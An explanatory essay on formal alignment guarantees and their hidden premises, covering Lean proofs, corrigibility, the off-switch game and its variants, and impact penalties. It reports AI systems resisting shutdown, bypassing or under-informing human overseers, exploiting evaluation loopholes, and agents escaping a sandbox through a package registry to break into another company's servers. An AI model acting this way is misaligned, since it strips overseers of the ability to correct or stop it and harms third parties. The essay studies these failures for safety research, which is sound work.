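# How formal alignment guarantees relocate difficulty into their assumptions

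## What a conditional safety guarantee says

AI alignment is the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers and users intend, and with keeping those systems correctable when they don't. Most of its methods are experimental, and developers train a system, test it and watch it in use. In a smaller body of work, researchers formally describe an AI system and its surroundings, define a safety property such as "the system never resists shutdown", and try to prove mathematically that the system has it.

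Every result of this kind is conditional. It has the form "if A, then S", where S is the safety property and A is a list of premises, meaning conditions that the theorem assumes and does not prove. A formal alignment guarantee, or guarantee for short, is a proved statement of that form. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, writes it as

A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ ⊢ P

which reads: from the premises A₁ to Aₙ taken together, the property P follows. The proof covers the step from left to right. It gives no reason to believe anything on the left.

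### A robot, a vase and a detector

A hypothetical cleaning robot has a camera and a vase detector. The detector is a neural network that outputs "vase" or "clear" for any path the robot's arm is about to take. Before each movement, the control program queries the detector and carries out the movement only if the output is "clear". The makers advertise a theorem that if the vase detector never errs, the robot never breaks a vase.

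The theorem is true. If the robot broke a vase, then its arm moved through a path with a vase in it, so the detector must have output "clear" for that path. That would be an error, and the theorem assumes the detector makes no errors.

The argument holds however the detector works and whatever a vase looks like. The hard part of building such a robot was telling a vase from a jug or a reflection in bad light, and the premise that the detector "never errs" assumes this problem is already solved. Moving a problem's difficulty from a theorem's conclusion into one of its premises is called relocation.

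The proof also uses only half of the premise, that the detector never misses a vase. It would still hold if the detector output "vase" for every path, but then the robot would never move and the floor would stay dirty. Gopinath points out more generally that a list of forbidden behaviours alone can be satisfied by a system that refuses every useful task. He therefore asks for a second list, of behaviours the system must remain able to produce.

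### What a proof checker certifies

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software generally does the checking because there are so many steps. In Lean, one such system, a person or an AI writes the proof in Lean's language, and a core program called the kernel accepts or rejects it.

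The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a day dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Those programs established that the theorem follows, but they could not check whether the formal sentence labelled "Riemann hypothesis" means what number theorists mean by it. That judgment was left to experts, who had vetted the wording.

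Proof checkers don't establish premises either. The *Axioms* chapter of the same Lean manual shows this in two lines of code. It declares a false statement as an axiom, and Lean then accepts a proof that 2 = 5. Lean can at least list the axioms behind any theorem so that readers can audit them. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) listed the axioms behind Alpöge's main theorems and found only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic.

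The same audit of the vase theorem would look just as clean, even though the theorem assumes a perfect detector. The audit lists only axioms, and the perfect detector is a hypothesis in the theorem's statement ("if the detector never errs, then …"), so a clean result is easy to misread. Gopinath, who publishes such listings for his own Lean proofs, warns that every hypothesis of the theorems still applies.

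In mathematics, a later proof can sometimes remove a premise. Number theorists had long published results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and Alpöge's proof made those results unconditional. A premise about the inside of somebody's kitchen can't be removed this way, because evidence can support it but logic alone can't settle it.

Premises can also contradict each other. Gopinath's example is a guarantee that an operator can always revoke an agent's authority, combined with an interface rule that lets the agent remove every means of revocation. Contradictory premises imply any conclusion, including safety, so a guarantee that rests on them is vacuous. A guarantee is also vacuous if its bound excludes nothing, such as a probability of harm of "at most 3". Finding one formal model in which all the premises are true rules out a contradiction, but it doesn't show that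 the premises hold in the deployed system. They may also hold for a while and then stop, in which case the proof is still valid but no longer applies.

### Four kinds of premise

The premises of alignment theorems fall into four kinds, according to what they are about. The vase theorem has one premise of each kind when its unstated assumptions are counted.

| Premise about | Typical content | In the vase example |
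|---|---|---|
| the human | The human judges well, or acts when action is due | Nobody puts a vase in the arm's path after the detector has checked it |
| learned components | A trained model is accurate, on average or in every situation | The detector never outputs "clear" for a path with a vase in it |
| the environment | The formal model covers everything the real surroundings can do | Vases break only when the arm strikes them |
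| the specification | The formal property captures what people meant by "safe" | "Break" includes cracks and chips |

Sorting assumptions by kind matters because different kinds need different evidence. Gopinath notes that engineers may be able to monitor conditions such as sensor error or response time while a system runs, but assumptions about human motives may be hard to check directly.

Premises about the environment are the easiest to overlook because they often enter through the choice of model and are never listed. Formal verification gives certainty for all cases within a model, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) puts it, but the guarantee is only as good as the model. In a commercial example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a record that an AI agent's payment stayed within budget does not establish that the service charged no extra fees.

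A larger example is from July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, trace the escape to the sandbox's package registry, which the tests had treated as a channel for fetching software but which could also send requests to other servers. They argue that a safety proof about the sandbox as modelled would have been valid and that the agents would still have escaped.

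Kang and Kim list four things that a safety proof depends on but does not establish. Two of them, the adequacy of the definitions and the fit between the model and the deployed system, are premises about the specification and the environment. The other two are the soundness of the proof checker and the consistency of the underlying mathematical theory. Every formal proof depends on these last two, so they rarely help in deciding whether one alignment guarantee is better than another.

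Real arguments mix different kinds of premise. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving an AI the goal of being shut down and putting the shutdown button just outside an inner box that confines it. Its informal theorem, with a one-sentence proof, is that developers will then never create a dangerously capable AI. The proof assumes that before developers try out any dangerous system, they will try a weaker one that can still leave the inner box. It also assumes that this system will leave at once and press the button, which is a premise about a learned component, and that the developers will then stop building stronger systems, which is a premise about people. The paper concedes that these assumptions are rather strong, but expects that making them explicit will be instructive. It is instructive, because it shows that much of the doubt about the conclusion belongs to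 the last premise, about what developers will do.

### Agents, objectives and corrigibility

Theorems about AI systems share a small vocabulary, most of it from decision theory. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed; the vase robot's policy is to move when the detector's output is "clear". A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, and the standard idealised agent takes whichever action has the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each course of events given that action.

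Often the utility is a sum of rewards R that arrive step by step, with later rewards counting for less:

U = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they give the agent a proxy objective, a stand-in they can write down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of its solutions met the objective as written by turning the circuit board's tracks into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

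Since a proxy objective is likely to contain such gaps, people will want to correct the agent later. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating anyone. An agent that maximises utility does not have this disposition by default. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) illustrates this with a simulated agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car earns the agent a reward of 2 until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. The agent can give up a tenth of a step's production to lobby for a later press. If its lobbying has any effect at all, the agent lobbies, even though nobody programmed it to oppose the public, because a later press gives it more time to earn 2 per car instead of 1.

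Soares and colleagues reduce the problem to a single shutdown button. They look for a utility function U that combines the agent's normal objective, U_N, with a second function that rewards shutting down, and they set five requirements:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause others to press it.
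4. U gives it an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if those agents obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects the agent maximises U_N.

The obvious design, which replaces U_N with the shutdown reward when the button is pressed, has trouble meeting the second and third requirements. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will give up some utility to make a press less likely if the shutdown reward is too low, and to make one more likely if it is too high. In 2015 they knew of no utility function that met all five requirements.

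Holtman proves that a certain design meets the five requirements. The proof relies on a premise about the environment, that the universe is what he calls non-hostile, because a hostile one may contain forces strong enough to break the agent's safety features. Holtman later found that an agent can provably meet all five requirements and still be less corrigible than its designers would like. So anyone who concludes that an agent is corrigible because it meets the requirements is also relying on a premise about the specification.

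### When moving the difficulty is progress

The value of a conditional safety guarantee depends on whether its premises are weaker than the original safety claim, easier to establish, or easier to test. Having premises is not itself a flaw, because every theorem has them.

By that standard, the vase theorem has some value. If its assumptions about people and surroundings hold, the makers only have to examine one function, which gives each image one of two labels, instead of showing that the entire robot, including its motors, planning software and updates, is safe around vases. Engineers can examine that function without running the robot near a vase.

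Suppose the makers collect 10,000 photographs of paths with a vase in them, and the detector misses none. Standard statistics then puts its miss rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence, for homes like those in the photographs. This supports a weaker theorem than "never errs" would: the probability that the robot breaks a vase is at most the number of vases it meets times the miss rate. A robot that meets ten vases a day meets 3,650 a year, so the bound is about 1.1, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. With a million photographs and no misses, the bound drops to about 0.011, or roughly a 1% chance of a breakage in a year. The makers now know what they can promise and how much testing the promise requires. However, the figure rests on an average over the photographed homes, while the original theorem required the detector to be correct in every situation.

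The theorem is also useful after an accident. If a vase breaks, at least one premise was false, so investigators can start by checking a short list of premises.

Moving the difficulty into an assumption can also replace many unproved statements with one. Kang and Kim point out that a proof of a program's safety still depends on the consistency of the mathematical theory used in the proof, which the theory itself cannot prove. They consider this a good exchange because the safety of each new program would otherwise be a separate unproved statement, while all the proofs share one assumption, the theory's consistency, which logicians have studied for a century.

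Sometimes moving the difficulty into an assumption gains nothing. "Provided that the robot never makes a movement that breaks a vase, the robot never breaks a vase" is also a theorem, and Lean would accept it, but its premise only restates the original problem. Most published guarantees lie between this one and the detector, and it can take some work to see where.

Test results are also stronger evidence for some components than for others. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliable testing before deployment has become harder because AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A vase detector does neither, so an error-free record on a million photographs is good evidence that it will work in a similar kitchen. The same record is weaker evidence for a component that can recognise a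 test, even though the theorem's premise would be worded identically in both cases.

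## The off-switch game and its rational, informed human

Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would make an agent accept shutdown, but their candidates gave the agent a reason either to block the shutdown button or to press it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues instead modelled a robot that aims to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know what that utility is, so a human reaching for the switch is evidence about its objective. They proved that such a robot gains nothing by disabling its off switch if the human is rational. Later corrigibility proofs reuse the game, so its premises matter beyond this theorem.

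### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a small assistance game, a model in which a human and an AI share a payoff that only the human knows. Older papers call this model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) define an assistance game by the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, a rule for how actions change the state, a set of possible goals, a reward that depends on the goal, a discount factor, and starting probabilities that both players know.

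The robot learns about the human's goal by watching the human act. After each action, it multiplies the probability of each candidate goal by how likely the action would be if the human had that goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Designers have to supply the robot's starting probabilities, called a prior, and a model of how people with a given goal behave.

The off-switch game is small enough to solve by hand, but large assistance games are impractical to solve exactly because the robot would have to plan for every belief it might form. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits a system called AssistanceZero with the first scalable approach, in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

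### The three moves

The robot is considering a single action. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first, and it can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either presses the off switch or lets the action proceed. Both players then receive the same payoff:

| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets the action proceed |
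|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

"Act at once" covers every way of bypassing the human, including disabling the switch, so her choice makes no difference in that row.

A rational human lets the action proceed if U is zero or more and presses the switch otherwise. Let Δ be the expected payoff of waiting minus that of the better of the other two moves. Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues says that with a rational human

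Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

The first term is the expected benefit from cases where the action is good, and the second is the expected harm from cases where it is bad. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot assigns some probability to both, Δ is positive and waiting is strictly better.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.9 to the action being worth +10 and probability 0.1 to it being worth −40. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 4 = 5, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, a faultless human approves the action in the good case and stops it in the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 9. The difference of 4 between waiting and acting at once is the expected harm she prevents.

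The proof is a value-of-information argument. Free information can't lower a decision maker's expected payoff, because at worst it leaves the decision unchanged. The human's choice reveals whether U is positive or negative, which is all the robot needs to know. The argument requires her choice to depend on U. If lightning hit the switch half the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth 2.5, less than acting at once.

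### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose that the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the action is worth. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 40 × e = 9 − 13e

This is more than 5 as long as e is below 4/13, or about 31%. If the human errs more often than that, the robot will bypass her, and by its own calculation, doing so will serve her better.

The limit depends heavily on how confident the robot is. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, acting at once is worth 9.95 and waiting is worth 9.99 − 10.03e, so the robot waits only if e is below about 0.4%. A human who errs 5% of the time keeps control of the earlier robot but not this one, and the two could easily be the same robot before and after a year of learning what its owner likes.

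In the extreme case where the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational (Corollary 1). A robot that is sure its action is worth 10 expects only 9.9 from asking a human who errs 1% of the time, so it acts without asking.

The robot's choice also depends on the kind of mistake the human makes. In the first example, if her only mistake is letting bad actions through, waiting is worth 9 − 4e, which never falls below 5, the value of acting without her. If her only mistake is stopping good actions, waiting is worth 9 − 9e, and the robot bypasses her once e passes 44%. So a robot that expects its action to be good will defer to a careless supervisor but bypass a sufficiently overcautious one, which is an awkward property in a safety mechanism.

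People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a "noisily rational" human, who lets the action proceed with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures how noisy her choices are. At β near 0 she is rational, and at very large β she chooses almost at random. At β = 10 she blocks the +10 action 27% of the time but lets the −40 action through less than 2% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 6.5 to the first robot, which still defers, and about 7.3 to the second, which does not defer.

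For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Theorem 2 gives the incentive to wait as

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly approval becomes more likely as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's choices follow U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler has poor judgment, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

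Making the robot more uncertain strengthens its incentive to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that too much uncertainty lowers the payoff. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. The loss from exceeding that level gets steeper as the number of actions to choose from grows.

Designers could also program the robot to assume that e is zero. It would always be willing to wait, even for a human who errs, because its choice depends on its model of her, not her actual behavior. But it would also take every mistaken approval as proof that the action was good, and act on that conclusion.

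The proof is short because it assumes that the human always judges correctly what is good for her, which moves the difficulty of knowing this into the premise. This assumption is explicit, but the model has others built in: the robot's prior and reward model are correct, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, asking her has no downside, she is the robot's only source of information, and the game ends after one round. Other researchers have removed several of these in turn.

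### A wrong reward model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which the robot may have a bug. The robot must choose between a safe and a risky action. The human recommends one, and the robot decides whether to follow the recommendation. The rewards depend on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows its value. The robot's program includes a formula for calculating the rewards from θ. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error in that formula, and the robot doesn't know about the error.

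| Action | Reward if θ = 0 | Reward if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true formula | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, formula with the sign error | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ and still treats the human's orders as evidence about it. But under its formula the risky action is better for both values of θ, so nothing she does can change its choice. She loses 50 in the 5% of games where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers her average over all games by 2.5. The other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9, because no outcome gives her more than 2, so she loses on average however she plays.

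Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot is allowed to decide whether to obey it. Under the faulty formula, shutting down scores 0 and continuing scores at least 2, so the robot continues.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down whenever it receives the command, whatever its calculations favour. The human can now order the safe action first and shutdown second. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1. A faulty one takes the risky path, receives the command and shuts down, earning 0. The average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

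The repair fails if the robot can reach its goal by a route on which the command doesn't work. The faulty robot takes that route, and the loss is 2.5 again. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a working robot would also shut down and the human would gain nothing. Carey also tries a shutdown reward equal to what the robot would have expected from continuing. This restores the 0.9 if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases that reward, for instance because the robot can use the button's hardware for something else.

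None of this contradicts Theorem 1, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct. Carey objects that a shutdown button is for cases where every other assurance has failed, whereas the theorem's guarantee requires an error-free prior and reward formula. He would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify, in a robot with no incentive to remove or ignore it. Assuming that engineers can verify such a module is far weaker than assuming a correct reward model, because the module is a short piece of code. Ensuring that the robot has no such incentive is much the same problem that Soares and colleagues left open. Carey thought it feasible but offered no design.

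### A human who can't see everything

In the original game, the human knows U. In practice, an AI system may have seen files, code output or sensor data that its supervisor hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the human perfectly rational and the payoff shared, but lets each player see only part of the situation.

Their main example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that is either legacy, which works on version 1.0, or modern, which works on 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code pays as follows, and not running it pays 0:

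| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, running the code has an average payoff of −1, so the human presses the switch. On version 2.0, the average is +2, so she lets it run. The expected payoff is half of 2, which is 1.

The human makes the wrong decision about legacy code on both versions. She stops it on version 1.0, where running it would have yielded +3, and allows it on version 2.0, where it yields −1. The assistant therefore does better to run legacy code without asking, for an average of +1, and to wait for her decision only with modern code, which she stops on 1.0 and allows on 2.0, for an average of +2.5. Legacy and modern code are equally likely, so the overall average is 7/4. This is the best average the two can achieve, and it requires the assistant to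 bypass a perfectly rational human half the time.

Garber and colleagues also show when the original result still holds. If the human knows everything the assistant knows, there is an optimal strategy in which the assistant always waits. If the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to wait. In the file example, a one-word message from the assistant, "legacy" or "modern", would restore full deference and raise the payoff to 2.

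It would be natural to conclude that telling the human more always makes the assistant more deferential, but this is false. In a second version of the game there are three equally likely systems and two types of code, A and B:

| Human's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best strategy is for the assistant to wait for her approval before running either type of code. She blocks everything on version 1 and allows everything on version 2, for a payoff of 1. If she can see the full number, she can also allow code B on version 1.1, where it earns 3. But she still can't see the type of code, so allowing code on version 1.1 would also let code A run there, where it does harm, and she would still block code A on version 1.0, where it helps. The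 best strategy is now for the assistant to run code A without asking and wait for approval only with code B. The payoff rises to 4/3, and the assistant consults the human less than it did when she could see only the first digit.

More communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one message to those the assistant can send changes its behavior from always waiting to almost never waiting. They also consider a human who doesn't infer anything from the assistant's decision to wait. Giving her more information can lower the payoff, so the assistant can have an incentive to keep her less informed.

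In these examples, bypassing the human raises her payoff in the game. That is reassuring only if the payoff captures everything she cares about, and the paper points out that such formulas often can't express complicated preferences. It also leaves open how often games like these come up in real life. Still, it disproves the general claim that a rational human is enough. The missing premise is that she knows what the AI knows, which becomes harder to meet as AI systems become more capable.

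### Questions that cost something

Asking takes up people's time. In the running example, a faultless answer is worth 4 to the first robot and 0.04 to the second, so each will ask only if the time lost matters less than that. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, describe a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. That robot would be safe but practically useless, whereas one that accounts for people's time will sometimes act on an uncertain guess, though it will still shut down if someone tells it to.

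Freedman and Gleave also let the game run for 100 rounds. The robot proposes an action, and the human tells it to shut down. In the one-round game the robot would have nothing to lose by obeying, but with 99 rounds left and other actions to propose, it does nothing for the rest of the round and then proposes another. They restore obedience by giving the human a third answer, "wait", so that an order to shut down can no longer mean "try something else".

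Longer games also make the rationality premise harder to believe, because people have to judge plans with many steps. One possible remedy is to ask about one small step at a time, but this multiplies the number of questions and so the total effort they take. A reader objected in a comment under the post that someone approving individual bits sent over an internet connection would find each decision simple but have no idea what the bits would do.

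In this analysis, the robots that break the strict definition of corrigibility mostly pause or gather more information, and they are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. But their robots have correct reward models, and Carey's robot, whose reward model is faulty, goes ahead with the harmful action.

### Broad priors and models of human error

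Defenders of assistance games answer that these failures come from badly specified robots. They say a robot should start with a broad prior that rules out very little and an explicit model of how people make mistakes. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange in which Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, argued for the broad prior to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the *Corrigibility* paper. Russell said that a robot could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. He added that a robot whose best available objective is 0.1% off would still deliver at least 99.9% of the achievable value.

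Carey's game is a fair test of this reply, which succeeds at first. Suppose the robot gives some probability to the formula with the correct sign and believes, as Carey's robots do, that the human errs less than 1% of the time. She is then about a hundred times more likely to order a shutdown if continuing has a payoff of −50 than if it is harmless. The robot will therefore obey her even if it initially considers the bug unlikely and gives the correct sign a probability of only 2%.

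However, somebody has to leave that room for every error that could matter. Carey points out that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Real systems will therefore use approximations, and each approximation rules something out. Testing the model's predictions can miss these errors too. Carey discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the robot obeys for a trial period, tests whether its model predicts the human's choices, and defers permanently if it doesn't. Suppose the model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot always performs the bad version. The model predicts the human's choices perfectly, so the robot passes the test and then does harm indefinitely, never shutting down if "shut down" was the good version.

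Yudkowsky objects that a robot stops asking questions once it expects no further useful answers, which can happen well before it is certain. If its model of human values is wrong at that point, it will act on the wrong model. It can also foresee this moment, so it may protect itself now, collect the remaining evidence and then act. Russell replied that a robot would skip asking permission to "keep observing" only if it were sure that doing so was harmless. The two disagree mainly about whether the robot could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct.

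The off-switch paper concedes part of Yudkowsky's point. It acknowledges an important limitation: in its model, the robot's only source of information is whether the human presses the switch. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide later. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference is "hostage to the information architecture as well as to calibration".

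The second half of the reply, an explicit model of human error, can make a robot less deferential. If the robot with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 is correctly informed that its owner errs 5% of the time, it will bypass her, although it would have waited if it had thought her faultless. Her average payoff goes up, but she can no longer stop the robot.

The error model is hard to learn as well. If the owner stops the robot every time it starts to tidy the desk, she may dislike tidying, or she may like it but panic at sudden movement. Both explanations fit her behaviour equally well, but they call for opposite actions. More observations of the same kind won't distinguish between them, so the designers have to assume something about how people err.

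The defenders are right that a well-specified assistant with accurate beliefs serves its user well, including when it overrules her. But people want an off switch mainly for when the assistant's beliefs are inaccurate. A broad prior makes such cases rarer, though it doesn't establish how rare they are.

### Newer versions of the game

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the theorem to robots that learn from data. In its version of the game, the human first sends the robot a record of her choices between options. The robot estimates her utility from the record, then acts, defers or does nothing. If she is fully rational, the robot always stays under her supervision. If she makes mistakes, it defers only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility, a conclusion that *The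 AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) had already reached. Many standard neural networks produce only a single best estimate, which puts them in the position of the certain robot in Corollary 1. Even explicit uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference, as the 0.999 example shows.

Benavoli and colleagues also found that ordinary training data can make people look less rational than they are. Developers of language models often ask annotators to pick the better of two answers and don't let them decline. Someone who finds the two incomparable may pick at random and choose differently the next day. The robot treats this as error, which weakens its reason to defer. They propose letting people say that they can't choose. They give the shutdown command itself absolute priority over every other task instead of relying on uncertainty, which is closer to Carey's hard-coded response than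 to the original theorem.

Experiments with language models bear on the theorem only indirectly, because developers haven't built these models to solve assistance games. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once told how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. This fits the idea that a shutdown request works better when it makes clear what the human wants. Thorstad notes that the Schlatter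 study tested a single task in which continuing did no significant harm.

In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac published the most direct attempt to strengthen the original approach. They begin with a failure of the standard robot, which infers people's goals by assuming they act as if they were alone. In their example, a human and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The human adds one block, then the robot adds the last. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

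Suppose the human wants shape A and puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted A would always do this, and someone who wanted B would do it half the time. If the robot's prior probability for A was b, it updates that probability to 2b/(1 + b). When b is 0.2, the result is one third, so the robot still thinks B is more likely, puts its block on top and completes shape B. If she had put her block on top instead, the robot would have been sure she wanted B and completed it by putting its own block at the side. Whenever b is below one third, no move gets her shape A, even if the robot thinks she is perfectly rational.

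Their alternative is a robot that assumes the human chooses her actions partly to inform it. The robot infers that if she had wanted B, she would have put her block on top, because that removes all doubt, so a block at the side must mean A. It then completes the right shape under any prior that doesn't exclude A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game, and that computing it takes little more work than if the robot had known the goal from the start.

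The proof covers only action-separable games, in which every possible goal has its own signalling actions that would not be the best choice under any other goal, and the human loses no reward by using them. The result also holds only in the limit where both players are fully rational. For values of b below one third, the precision required of the human grows exponentially with the precision she attributes to the robot. "Corrigible" here means that she can steer the robot to any goal on its list, and the model has no off switch. The robot's prior matters much less than in the 2016 theorem, but the human has to do more. She must know what she wants, act on it without error, and work out how the robot will interpret each of her actions.

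## Impact penalties and their safe baseline

An impact measure penalizes actions that change the world, or the agent's own options, more than a baseline action such as doing nothing would. Designers give a robot an ordinary task and subtract reward for whatever else it changes, so that it cleans the floor without breaking the vase even if it has no idea that anyone values vases. This requires less of the robot than an assistance game does, where it has to learn what its user wants and can do harm if it learns something false.

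The best-known impact penalty was introduced without a bound on harm. A 2026 theorem gives a bound for a closely related penalty, and its proof relies mainly on the assumption that the baseline action is always safe.

### Why side effects may be easier than values

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits an agent's reward into a part about the task and a part about everything else. Designers can usually write the first part, because the task is what they built the agent for. The second part has to cover everything that should stay as it is, which nobody can list in full. An impact penalty is a rough substitute for this second part. It relies on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so most large changes are for the worse.

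*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) explains why this substitute might be easier to get right than a full account of human values. The measure has to be accurate only for small changes, since larger ones only need to register as "large". An overestimate makes the system less useful but no less safe. Crude indicators are often enough. The disappearance of the Moon would count as a large impact even for people who don't care about the Moon, because so much else would follow from it. People also agree more about how big an event is than about whether it is good. Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a major event. Where people disagree about size, a cautious designer can use the highest estimate.

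A penalty is also more flexible than a ban. An agent forbidden from doing anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because it can't break eggs. With a penalty, it can break them because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty, but it still avoids breaking a vase when that would save only a few seconds, which are worth less than the penalty.

### Measuring a change against a default

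The omelette and the vase come from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Their measure, relative reachability, penalises an agent for putting possible future states out of its own reach. The reachability R(s; x) of a state x from the current state s is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. In between, it shrinks with the number of steps needed. If s′ is the baseline state, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states x:

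d(s; s′) = average over x of max{R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0}

If a robot can move freely in a room with two vases, and we ignore how long each trip takes, breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, namely those in which that vase is whole. The penalty is therefore 1/2. Breaking both leaves only a quarter of the states within reach, so the penalty is 3/4. A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline state, gives 1 in both cases, so it would not deter a robot that had broken one vase from breaking the other. Relative reachability also becomes a weaker deterrent in a room full of vases, because each further vase broken adds half as much to the penalty as the one before, and the eleventh adds less than a thousandth.

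The choice of baseline state matters just as much. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent has a reason to stop anything irreversible, even if the agent didn't cause it. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where the agent takes a dish off the belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it.

The baseline can instead be the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This removes the interference but creates a new problem called offsetting. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to end the deviation.

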